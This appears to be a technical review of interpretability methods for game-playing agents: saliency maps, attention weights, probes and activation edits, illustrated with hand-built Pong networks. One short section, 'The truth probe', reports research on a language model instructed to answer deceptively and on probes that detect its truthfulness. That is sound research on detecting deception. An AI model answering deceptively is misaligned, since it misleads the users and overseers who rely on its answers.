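Their objection is fairly strong for Atari, where a few bright objects move on a plain background and almost any attention map will highlight them. The two-ball Pong experiment of Beylier and colleagues happens to come close to the kind of test that Yona and Greenfeld recommend. The pictures were the same and only the relevant ball differed, yet the attention profiles separated the agents almost completely. Despite any faults in relevance propagation, the profiles therefore depended on what the agents had learned.

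Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out another problem. Maps score better on these tests the more they change, so a map of pure noise scores well because it changes completely every time. Gradient maps are noisy, and some of their success may come from the noise. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so anything the lower layers ignore, such as the flat surface of a lake, should stay dark in a faithful map. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images in order of saliency and watched how the output changed, relevance propagation and guided backpropagation did better than gradients. That ranking isn't neutral, because Binder helped to invent relevance propagation and covering parts of an image is itself a distortion. The point about noise doesn't depend on the ranking, since it follows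 from the mathematics of the similarity measure.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the weight test to agents. It compared five perturbation methods on DQN agents for four games, using 1,000 states from each. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues depended less on the output layer than a simpler method that covers patches with a solid colour. This may be because the blur method's formula adds up the changes in all the outputs. Even a random output layer tends to turn a large change in the last hidden layer into a large change in the outputs. The map may therefore show how much blurring each patch changes the hidden layer, regardless of which action the change favours.

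Huber and colleagues also point out that each output of a DQN agent combines how good the situation is with how much better one action is than another. A region can be bright because it signals that the agent is winning, even if it doesn't affect the next move. The methods performed quite differently depending on which quantity the researchers measured.

### Attention weights as explanations

Researchers on language models have disagreed about how much attention weights explain, even though the weights are part of the network's own computation. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often agreed only weakly with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that replacing the weights for one input at a time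 proves little, because the weights and the rest of the network are trained together. They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, and found that the alternative weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. Part of the disagreement was about whether an explanation has to be the only one possible.

For agents, the natural test case comes from Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. Their Atari agent first turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, each holding a list of values. Four attention heads then compare a query, generated from the agent's memory, with every position. Each head assigns weights that add up to one and returns a weighted sum:

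*a*ᶜ = Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ · *V*ᵢⱼᶜ

*A*ᵢⱼ is the weight on position (*i*, *j*), and *V*ᵢⱼᶜ is the *c*-th value stored there. Everything the agent takes from the current frame passes through these four sums, so a position with zero weight contributes nothing at that step. A saliency map of an ordinary network can't guarantee this. The design didn't reduce performance much either, since the agent's median score across the games was higher than those of two comparable agents without attention.

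Mott and colleagues checked whether small attention weights carried useful information. They set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the agent on four games. Its scores stayed broadly the same. They also inserted an extra fish into the picture in Seaquest, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the pixels, so the shot did not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

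The fish clearly affected the agent's actions, and given the architecture, it must have done so through the attention sums. Atrey and colleagues would still classify the extra fish as a distortion, because the game state never changed. But it was probably less unusual an input for the network than a blur would have been, which suggests that the classes are only a rough guide to how unusual a picture is for an agent.

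The weights don't show what information the agent takes from a position. The values at each position come from layers that mix neighbouring regions and earlier frames, so a position highlighted near the ball could give the agent the ball's height, its speed or its distance from something nearby. In Breakout, Mott and colleagues describe "trip wires", points on the ball's path where attention stays until the ball crosses and the agent moves. This reading of the maps is plausible, but Atrey and colleagues list it among the claims that no experiment had tested.

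### Checking against a known answer

Most of these checks have no correct map to compare with. Yona and Greenfeld had one because they designed their tasks so that only one object could determine the label, which isn't guaranteed in an ordinary game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of saliency in agents. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that without independent knowledge of a mechanism, an explanation can be stated confidently and be wrong, with no way to tell. They note that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the experiment where they had inserted the relevant pixels themselves.

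They use the games console as the test object. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 in software so that gradients can pass through it, and their versions exactly reproduced the memory and screen of a standard emulator on all 64 supported games. Researchers can inspect the whole path from joystick to pixel, so they can detect a wrong attribution along it. This makes the console a useful complex system for testing saliency methods, but a method that works on it could still fail on a trained agent, whose mechanism nobody wrote down.

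### What changing the game can settle

A game-level intervention shows the agent an image rendered by the game itself and requires no access to the network. Blüml and colleagues built more than 224 variations of 33 games by overwriting the games' memory, which added almost no running time. To freeze the enemy in Pong, their program reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, writes the enemy's previous height back into memory.

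An agent may do badly in a changed game because the game is harder, so Blüml and colleagues mostly made the games easier. In one version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. Moving traffic can't explain a failure there, though the agent might still fail because stationary cars are unfamiliar. Agents that received lists of objects instead of pixels coped well with changes of colour but still did much worse under most changes to the gameplay, so unfamiliar images are not the whole explanation.

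The game can draw a valid screen that no agent would ever have met in training, such as an Amidar screen with 3,000 points on the first step. Agents with memory are also difficult to test because they may still retain information from before the change. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on such agents.

Changing the game can separate quantities that are linked only by how the game is programmed, as freezing the enemy paddle does in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues cite a similar case in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end of the level.

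A researcher cannot change the gap between the ball and the paddle without changing the height of at least one of them. But they can move both up by the same amount, and if the agent's action stays the same in many such tests, its behaviour probably depends only on the gap. Even then, one network might compute the gap in an early layer and act on it, while another might carry the two heights separately to the output. If both networks choose the same action in every state, a researcher cannot distinguish them by changing the game.

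Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as distance and speed from the inputs of their neural agents, and scores fell significantly in only one of nine games. They explain that a neural network can recompute the relations from the objects' positions. To find out whether a particular network does this, and whether its actions depend on the result, we would have to study its activations.

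## A small worked example in which attention and use come apart

The network below has three hidden units, few enough that we can work out by hand which features it attends to, which it encodes and which it uses. We chose its weights, rather than training it, so that these three sets of features differ. Because we know its mechanism completely, we can check each method's results against it.

The input is a frame of Pong reduced to three numbers: the ball's height *b* = 5, the height of the agent's paddle *p* = 2, and the displayed score *s* = 2. The function relu(*x*) equals *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise.

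- *u*₁ = relu(*s*) = 2
- *u*₂ = relu(*s*) = 2
- *d* = relu(*b* − *p*) = 3
- *f* = *u*₁ − *u*₂ + *d* = 3

The output *f* is how strongly the agent prefers to move up. The units *u*₁ and *u*₂ hold the same number on every frame and cancel, so the displayed score never affects the output. The gap between ball and paddle, held in *d*, decides everything. (When the ball is below the paddle, *d* is zero and the agent has no preference. A usable agent would need another unit for moving down.)

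### What the saliency maps show

The first method is relevance propagation, with the rules that Beylier and colleagues chose for games. The output's relevance is 3, and the three hidden units contribute +2, −2 and +3 to the output. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule drops the −2 and divides the relevance in the ratio 2 to 3, so *u*₁ receives 1.2 and *d* receives 1.8. All of *u*₁'s share goes to the score. The ball and the paddle feed *d* with weights of 1 and −1. They divide *d*'s share in proportion to the squares of these weights, which are equal, so each receives 0.9.

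The score therefore gets 40% of the relevance, more than either the ball or the paddle. In the custom Pong games of Beylier and colleagues, agents attended to the displayed scores first, then to the balls, and to their own paddle last. A network that ignores the score can produce the same kind of profile, so the profile alone doesn't show that the agents began by relying on the score.

The mistake comes from dropping the −2. With α = 2 and β = 1, the score receives 2.4 through *u*₁ and −3 through *u*₂, and the total of −0.6 is still wrong. Sharing relevance in proportion to the signed contributions would give 2 and −2, so the score would correctly receive zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires that an input should always receive zero if the function does not depend on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods,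 still lists this requirement among the standard axioms.

The gradient meets the requirement, since it is 0 for the score, 1 for the ball and −1 for the paddle. Its signs also show that raising the ball pushes the agent up and raising the paddle pushes it down. But if the ball is at 1 instead of 5, *d* is zero and stays zero when the ball moves slightly. The gradient is then zero for all three inputs, even though moving the ball back to 5 would bring *f* back to 3.

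Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions like this. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies each input's average by how far that input moved. With a baseline of zeros, it assigns 0 to the score, 5 to the ball and −2 to the paddle, which add up to the output. But it still fails when the whole line lies in a flat region. With the ball at 1, *d* is zero all along the line, and the map is blank again.

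### Another network with the same gradient

Now take a network without a unit for the gap:

*g* = relu(*b*) − relu(*p*) = 5 − 2 = 3

Network *g* carries the two heights separately to the output. It gives the same output as network *f* on every frame where the ball is level with the paddle or above it.

| Method | Network *f*: score, ball, paddle | Network *g*: score, ball, paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 3, 0 |
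| Gradient | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0, 5, −2 | 0, 5, −2 |

The gradient maps are identical, and so are the integrated gradients, because the two functions agree everywhere those methods evaluate them. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions, since otherwise a map would reflect accidents of training. This requirement is reasonable for studying which inputs matter, but it is a serious limit for studying how the network gets from the inputs to the action. When two networks compute the same function, no method that satisfies the requirement can show that only one of them has a unit for the gap.

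Relevance propagation does give the two networks different maps, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar pair of networks to criticise it. The difference is not much help here. Neither map has an entry for the gap, and the map for network *g* gives the paddle no relevance, although moving the paddle by one unit changes the output by one unit. Somebody comparing the maps might decide that network *g* responds only to the ball.

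### Decoding the score

A probe on the hidden layer of network *f* can recover the displayed score perfectly from *u*₁ alone, *u*₂ alone, or their average.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. Its network receives three numbers, and the hidden units hold the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number. The output reads only the sum of all three. Probes can recover the other two values perfectly, but the units that hold them have outgoing weights of zero, so a researcher who inspected the weights would notice at once that nothing reads them. In network *f*, by contrast, the output reads both copies of the score, with weights of 1 and −1. A researcher who followed the connections forward from *u*₁ alone would think that the score matters, and would have to consider both paths together to see that it doesn't.

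Probing can't separate *f* from *g* either, because a linear probe recovers the gap perfectly from both whenever the ball is above the paddle.

### Editing the score

The probe that reads *u*₁ and the probe that reads the average agree on every frame the agent could see, but the choice between them matters when a researcher uses the probe to edit.

Suppose the researcher raises the decoded score from 2 to 4 by making the smallest possible change to the activations. For the averaged probe, this change adds 2 to both copies. The output is still 4 − 4 + 3 = 3, and the researcher correctly concludes that the agent doesn't use the score. For the probe on *u*₁, the smallest change adds 2 to *u*₁ and leaves *u*₂ alone. The output becomes 4 − 2 + 3 = 5, so a higher score seems to make the agent more inclined to move up.

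| Edit to network *f* | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *d* | Output | Real frame with these activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | the original |
| Score to 4, averaged probe | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | same frame with *s* = 4 |
| Score to 4, probe on *u*₁ | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | none |
| Copy activations from a frame with *s* = 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | same frame with *s* = 4 |
| Gap to 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | same frame with *b* = 3 |

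The edit through *u*₁ goes wrong because it combines two changes. Written as changes to (*u*₁, *u*₂), it is (2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1). The (1, 1) part raises both copies together, as a higher score would, and has no effect on the output. The whole effect of 2 comes from the (1, −1) part, which is unrelated to the score and makes the copies differ, which never happens in a real frame.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this pattern in general. They call a direction disconnected if it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and dormant if it could affect the output but does not vary on real inputs. When an edit is made along a mixture of the two, the disconnected part sets the size of the edit and the dormant part changes the output. In their three-unit example, an input *x* produces hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output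 is twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. If *x* = 2 and we copy in the value from *x* = 4, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, the hidden values become (3, 1, 2) and the output becomes 4. A successful edit should give this output, but here the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still holds 2.

One could object that the result of 5 isn't false, because *u*₁ does affect the output. Makelov and colleagues consider a version of this objection, in which a component holds two signals that both carry the variable and normally cancel. They think it unlikely as a general account of the cases they found in a trained language model. But network *f* does contain two such signals. The edit gives correct information about *u*₁, and the error is treating *u*₁ as the score. Changing the score changes both copies, so a test of whether the agent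 uses the score must change both.

Duplicate copies can also hide real use. Suppose the output were *u*₂ + *d*, so that a higher score really did make the agent move up. Editing through the probe on *u*₁ would leave the output at 5, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the score is unused. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) address this failure in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, where they edit the activations of trained agents. They use dropout, randomly hiding some of the probe's inputs during training so that it learns to read every copy. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes the same remedy for language models. In network *f*, dropout would push the probe towards the average of *u*₁ and *u*₂, which would also prevent the false sign of use.

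### Catching the bad edit

After the edit through *u*₁, the probe on *u*₁ reads 4, the averaged probe reads 3, and a probe on *u*₂ still reads 2. The edit is incomplete in Canby and colleagues' sense, and a probe that was not used to make it can show this.

Copying activations is another check. The researcher runs the network on a frame with *s* = 4 and the same ball and paddle, records both copies of the score, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and inserts them into the original run. The output stays at 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use a copy of the whole state as the reference for any edit that changes only part of it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect exceeds the whole effect exactly when the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. Copying *u*₁ alone adds 2 to the output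 and copying *u*₂ alone subtracts 2, so a researcher who tried only *u*₁ would find an effect of 2 even though copying the whole layer has no effect.

Copying the whole layer can expose an inflated effect, but it can't show which part of the layer carries a variable, because it makes the network compute what it would have computed for the other frame.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common editing methods often produce activations outside the natural range. They argue that whether this does harm depends on the claim being tested, which is a reason not to reject every such edit. In a small network they worked out by hand, a standard edit moved one input into another class only by switching on a unit that was off for every real input.

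Network *f* shows why an edit's distance from real points is a poor guide to whether it will mislead. A Pong game ends at 21, so setting both copies of the score to 50 gives a point about 41 units from the nearest real one, but the output is still correctly 3. The misleading edit, with copies of 4 and 2, is only about 1.4 units from the real point where both are 3. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models and likewise found that distance from ordinary activations did not reliably expose false successes.

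### What editing adds

Changing the displayed score in the game is enough to show that it doesn't affect the output, which stays at 3 for every value. Only the gap requires editing, because no change to the game can isolate it.

Setting *d* to 1 in network *f* gives an output of 1, the same output as a real frame with the ball at 3 or one with the paddle at 4. The researcher has correctly predicted the output from the value of *d*, a relational variable, without moving either object on the screen. A saliency score cannot be tested this way because it measures how much something mattered, not what the network would do if it were different.

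Geiger and colleagues illustrate the point with a network that adds four numbers, 3, 4, 5 and 2. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two and another holds the sum of the last two. Both sums are 7, and so are both units' integrated gradients scores. They do not call this a mistake, since the units contribute equally, but the scores leave out what each unit represents. If we replace the first unit's value with its value from an input that begins with 1 and 1, the output falls from 14 to 9. If we instead take the value from an input that differs only in the last two numbers, the output stays at 14. These edits show that the unit combines the first two numbers, which its score does not show.

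Editing can also reveal a difference between *f* and *g*. Suppose we copy single units into the original run from a frame with the ball at 8 and the paddle at 7, where the gap is 1. In network *f*, copying *d* gives an output of 1, as predicted. In network *g*, copying the ball's unit gives 8 − 2 = 6 and copying the paddle's unit gives 5 − 7 = −2. Neither output is 1, because no single unit in *g* has the role that *d* has in *f*.

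The test depends on looking at single units. If a researcher instead edits network *g* along the weights of its gap probe, the ball's unit falls from 5 to 4 and the paddle's rises from 2 to 3. The output is then 1, as in network *f*. So the output of *g* also follows the gap, but this edit changes the gap only by changing both heights. In a larger agent, any later layer that used the ball's actual height would receive the wrong one.

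## Choosing the variable to test and training a probe for it

An attention profile can show that most of an agent's saliency falls on the ball, but not what information about the ball the agent uses. The agent might respond to the ball's height, its height relative to the paddle, its velocity, or the height at which it will reach the agent's side of the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues defined quantities like these for their readable agents as functions of object positions. A distance is one object's position minus another's, a velocity is calculated from an object's current and previous positions, and a landing point is one object's position projected onto another's path. With the enemy paddle removed from its inputs, their Pong agent used positions, distances and velocities but no landing points, and still averaged 17.5, where a perfect score is 21. That a good player predicts where the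 ball will land is therefore one hypothesis among several, even though a person might expect it of any good player.

Candidates are worth testing against each other only if they predict different behaviour. Take a simplified Pong in which heights run from 0 to 10, and three frames:

- Frame A: the ball is at 6, falls by 1 per step and is 5 steps away. The paddle is at 4.
- Frame B: the ball is at 9, falls by 1 per step and is 2 steps away. The paddle is at 4.
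- Frame C: the ball is at 6, moves horizontally and is 5 steps away. The paddle is at 8.

| What the agent steers by | Frame A | Frame B | Frame C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball height (up if the ball is in the upper half) | up | up | up |
| Offset (towards the ball's current height) | up | up | down |
| Velocity (the way the ball is moving) | down | down | stay |
| Landing point (towards 1, 7 and 6) | down | up | down |

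The game can render all three frames, so a researcher could eliminate some candidates just by watching the agent's moves. Editing the agent's activations also requires predicting how it will move. If the agent steers by a landing point stored in its activations, changing that value from 1 to 7 in frame A should make the agent move up. Raising its stored value for the ball's height from 6 to 7 should leave it moving down, because the ball would then land at 2, which is still below the agent.

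### Where the labels come from

A probe learns from examples, so each candidate variable needs a true value for every frame. For a simulated robot, the physics simulator holds the positions and speeds. For Atari games, the console keeps the state of the game in 128 bytes of memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used the games' program code to work out what the bytes mean, and published labels for 22 games in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. Pong has six labelled variables: the ball's two coordinates, the vertical position of each paddle and the two scores.

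None of the six is a relation, but the offset and the velocity follow by subtraction. The landing point takes more work because the ball bounces off the top and bottom walls. If the ball is at height *b*, moves vertically by *v* per step and arrives in *T* steps, it would reach *u* = *b* + *vT* without walls. With walls at 0 and *H*, it arrives at

*L* = |*u* − 2*H* · round(*u* / 2*H*)|

For *b* = 8, *v* = 1, *T* = 5 and *H* = 10, *u* is 13 and the ball arrives at 7. A researcher can also let the game continue and record where the ball crosses.

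Labels read from the game's memory are exact, but they can describe things the agent didn't see. Delfosse and colleagues note that the ball flickers in Pong, so some frames don't show it. If a probe gets the ball's height right on one of these frames, the information must come from earlier frames or from another object, such as the enemy paddle. The probe should be scored separately on these frames.

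Without access to the memory, the labels have to come from the picture. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) located the ball with SAM2, a general-purpose image segmentation model. They used the result to train networks that predict future frames, but the same outlines could supply labels for a probe. Calculating velocities from these positions would increase the error. If the position errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the error in the difference between two positions has a standard deviation of about 4.2 pixels, which could hide much of the real motion.

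Some candidate variables describe the agent's own plans, which no simulator stores. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, labelled such variables using what an agent did later in a puzzle. The risk with these labels is that anything that predicts the agent's behaviour also predicts the label. A probe for "the paddle will move up soon" may succeed just by reading the preference for moving up that the network is about to output.

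### Layer, probe, data and score

The first step in training a probe is choosing which layer to read. The convolutional layers of a Pong agent keep the layout of the screen, so a probe can read one location or the whole grid. A single location in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the screen, so it can't hold the offset between a ball and a distant paddle. Velocity can't be computed from fewer than two frames, so if the agent sees one frame at a time, as in the network of Greydanus and colleagues, its memory units are the natural place to look for it. Training a probe at every layer and keeping them all is best, because the layer with the most accurate probe may not be the one that affects the action.

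The next choice is between a linear probe and a more flexible one. Davies and Khakzar note that a network has to make the relevant categories linearly separable by its last layer, which favours linear probes there, but that earlier layers may store information in other forms. As an extreme case against flexible probes, they describe attaching a language model to a frozen image network and training it to write captions. The language model is technically a probe, but its captions would not show that the image network knows how to write. A linear probe also gives a single direction to edit along, so it is the sensible default.

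The data matter more than the type of probe when two candidate variables are closely correlated. In Pong games played by a random agent, Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the enemy paddle, so a probe that read only the enemy paddle could account for about 99% of the variation in the ball's height (0.996² ≈ 0.992). Collecting more ordinary games wouldn't help. The version of Pong in which the enemy freezes separates the two heights, and a probe that reads only the paddle will fail on it.

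A skilled agent creates another correlation by playing well. It moves its paddle to where the ball will arrive, so just before contact the paddle's height and the landing point are nearly the same. Anand and colleagues collected frames from a random agent and from a trained agent that took a random action 20% of the time. The trained agent seems better here, since its random actions weaken the correlation and it still produces rallies. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the test frames should come from different games than the training frames.

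The score has to suit the variable. Suppose the label is whether the ball will bounce before it arrives, and the answer is yes in 5% of frames. A probe that always answers no is 95% accurate. The F1 score for a class combines precision *P* (how many of the probe's positive answers are right) with recall *R* (how many of the true cases it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, however rare they are. The probe that always answers no gets 0.97 for "no" and 0 for "yes", for an average of 0.49. Bush and colleagues used macro F1 because nothing further happens on most squares of their puzzle. Anand and colleagues also used F1, and left out variables that hardly varied. But they treated the 256 possible values of each byte as separate classes, so a prediction of the ball's height that is off by one counts as completely wrong. For heights and distances,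 a probe that predicts a number is easier to interpret, with its error measured in pixels.

### What each control rules out

A probe on the raw observation shows what a researcher could have read from the input without the network, which in Pong is a surprising amount. On a plain background, a linear probe can multiply each pixel between the paddles by its row number and add up the results, which gives the ball's height up to a constant factor and offset. Doing the same for the column of pixels containing the paddle, then subtracting, gives the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle. With two frames as input, subtracting the ball's height in the first from its height in the second gives its vertical velocity.

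A linear probe that finds these three quantities in the activations has therefore not found anything the network had to compute. But the landing point depends on the product of velocity and time, and on bounces, so no weighted sum of pixels gives it exactly. If a linear probe finds the landing point in the activations but not in the pixels, the network has computed at least part of it. For a fair comparison, the pixel probe also needs the earlier frames if the agent has memory.

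A probe may succeed even if the network never learned to compute the variable, because layers with random weights also combine pixels in nonlinear ways, and some of those combinations may be useful to the probe. Probing an untrained copy of the network tests for this. Anand and colleagues studied networks trained to represent game screens, not game-playing agents, but their results show how much information an untrained network can retain. Averaged over 22 games, probes on the untrained network reached an F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.14 for always guessing the most common value and 0.68 for probes on networks trained with their best method.

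Results vary widely around the average. Probes on the untrained network reached 0.58 on displays such as scores and clocks but only 0.19 on small objects such as balls. In Pong they reached 0.17, barely above the 0.10 for guessing, while the best training method reached 0.81. So a good probe for Pong's ball is much better evidence that training mattered than a good probe for a clock.

The third control tests whether the probe has memorised its answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. The language model can't have encoded these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang then subtracted accuracy on this control task from accuracy on real parts of speech:

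| Probe | Real task | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a percentage point and greatly increased its capacity to memorise. Dropout, which Tucker and colleagues used to make a probe read every copy of a variable, did not reliably reduce memorisation in nonlinear probes. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" to mean the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on a control task with random labels, but researchers who edit activations use the word for how little an edit disturbs other variables.

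*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. The method is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats a large difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. That goes too far, because a Pong probe could beat its control task by a wide margin while reading the enemy paddle instead of the ball.

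Agents don't have a vocabulary, so their control tasks must give the probe something else to memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem for states recorded along a language model's written reasoning. One of its controls gives all states at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps any information that position alone gives about the label. All 50 main probes outperformed the second control.

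This second control would adapt well to Pong. To test a landing-point probe, a researcher could group frames by the ball's position and the paddle's height, then shuffle the true landing points within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which landing points are typical for a given ball position. If the real probe does better, it must be using information beyond the two grouping variables, such as the ball's direction.

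### When there is no label

All of this assumes that somebody has thought of the right variable. A sparse autoencoder avoids the assumption because it learns its features without labels, but someone then has to work out what each feature means. Davies and Khakzar point out that this postpones the labelling and can add to it. A labelled set of frames can be reused for any network, but a researcher has to interpret the features again for every new autoencoder.

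Concept relevance propagation (Achtibat et al., cited by Beylier et al.) traces individual hidden units back to the input, giving a map for each unit. The attention profile does the same but then adds the maps together. A researcher could keep the maps separate, pick a unit whose map covers both ball and paddle, and check over many frames whether its activation follows the offset, the landing point or neither. The researcher would still end up with a labelled variable, but would have a better reason for choosing it.

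### A good probe for an unused variable

A probe for the ball's landing point could pass every control even if the agent never uses the landing point to choose its moves. The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues also estimates its future reward, and the landing point is useful for that estimate. The network might compute the landing point only to estimate reward, and choose its moves from the ball's current height.

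Elazar and colleagues were among the first to state clearly that a probe can read a property accurately without the model using that property, though they credit Ravichander and colleagues with a similar finding. Their method, amnesic probing, deletes the information a probe reads. They applied it to the start of a phrase and five other properties, and as a control they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94%.

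| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deleting it | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but they tested only six properties and could easily have missed a correlation. The deletions also differed enormously in size. Removing grammatical relations took 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm. The real evidence comes from the two phrase properties, which probes found easily and whose deletion did no harm. But even those deletions removed only what a linear probe could find.

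*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later found a problem with the deletion method. In two of three cases, deleting random directions hurt the main task more than deleting the property did. This didn't happen with two more precise methods. The problem weakens claims that a property matters, but it has less effect on the phrase results, where neither kind of deletion did much.

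### Counting objects in a picture

Probe accuracy can also point to the wrong layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer trained to count up to ten shapes. This kind of network divides an image into patches and represents each as a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. A separate class token collects information from the others, and the classifier uses it to predict the count.

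One experiment took an image with two objects, removed one, and copied tokens between the network's runs on the two images. In the early layers, copying the missing object's token into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying the token of the object present in both images also changed the answer to 2. That object looked identical in both, so its token must have picked up information about the rest of the picture.

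Linear probes ranked the layers in almost the opposite order. From object tokens, they read the total count poorly in the middle layers, where copying those tokens changed the answer, and with over 90% accuracy in the final layers, where copying had no effect. From the class token, they read the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only near the end. A researcher who edited each kind of token only where its probe first worked well would see no effect and might conclude that the network doesn't use the count.

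The mismatch is real, but it comes partly from the label the probe was trained on. Copying a token transfers everything in it, while the probe was trained to detect only the total. In one test with three objects, copying a middle-layer token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the token probably held something related to the count rather than the count itself. A probe for a different label might have found it. The probes were also trained on only about 750 images, which is few for tokens of 768 numbers. At the end of the network, object tokens can't affect the answer whatever they hold, because the classifier takes only the class token as input. Huang and Chang saw the same patterns in 20 pairs of images, all on one network.

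### The truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe whose direction does affect behaviour. The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly in the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model instructed to answer deceptively. Deleting the whole direction flipped 18% of the model's answers. They asked which parts of the direction were responsible for this effect.

The most influential parts were the few sparse autoencoder features that both matched the probe and ranked among those the output was most sensitive to. Deleting these shared features flipped more answers than deleting features that only matched the probe, and the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Deleting the 16 shared features flipped about twice as many answers as deleting the 16 that best matched the probe, even though the shared ones made up only 6% of the activations' length and the best-matching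 ones 14%.

One reason is that a feature can point in the probe's direction but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, deleting them flipped 17.6% of answers. The probe could therefore be used to find influential features, but not from its weights alone. Sensitivity alone was no better, since deleting the 16 features to which the output was most sensitive flipped only 5%.

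The direction in which answers change also matters. In a test on 800 statements, deleting shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features clearly affected the model's answers, but removing them did not make the model honest. These results come from one layer of one model.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried a standard logistic-regression probe and rejected it for the main analysis. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100% however strongly they penalised large weights, but the features it relied on changed. At the strongest penalty, only about 4 of its top 30 features matched those with no penalty. Similarly, two equally accurate landing-point probes for a Pong agent could point in different directions, and an edit along one might move the paddle while an edit along the other had no effect.

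## Changing the variable inside the network

Editing methods differ in how they turn a list of activations **h** into the altered list **h**′ that replaces it. Network *g* from the worked example is small enough to compare these methods on a single frame. Its hidden layer holds the ball's height and the paddle's height, which are 5 and 2 in this frame, so **h** = (5, 2). The probe **p** = (1, −1) gives the gap between them, **p** · **h** = 3.

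### Removing the variable

The simplest removal subtracts the part of **h** that lies along the probe:

**h**′ = **h** − **p** · (**p** · **h**) / |**p**|²

This turns (5, 2) into (3.5, 3.5), and the probe now reads zero. One such projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the variable along another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat it. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is the one that Elazar and colleagues used for amnesic probing:

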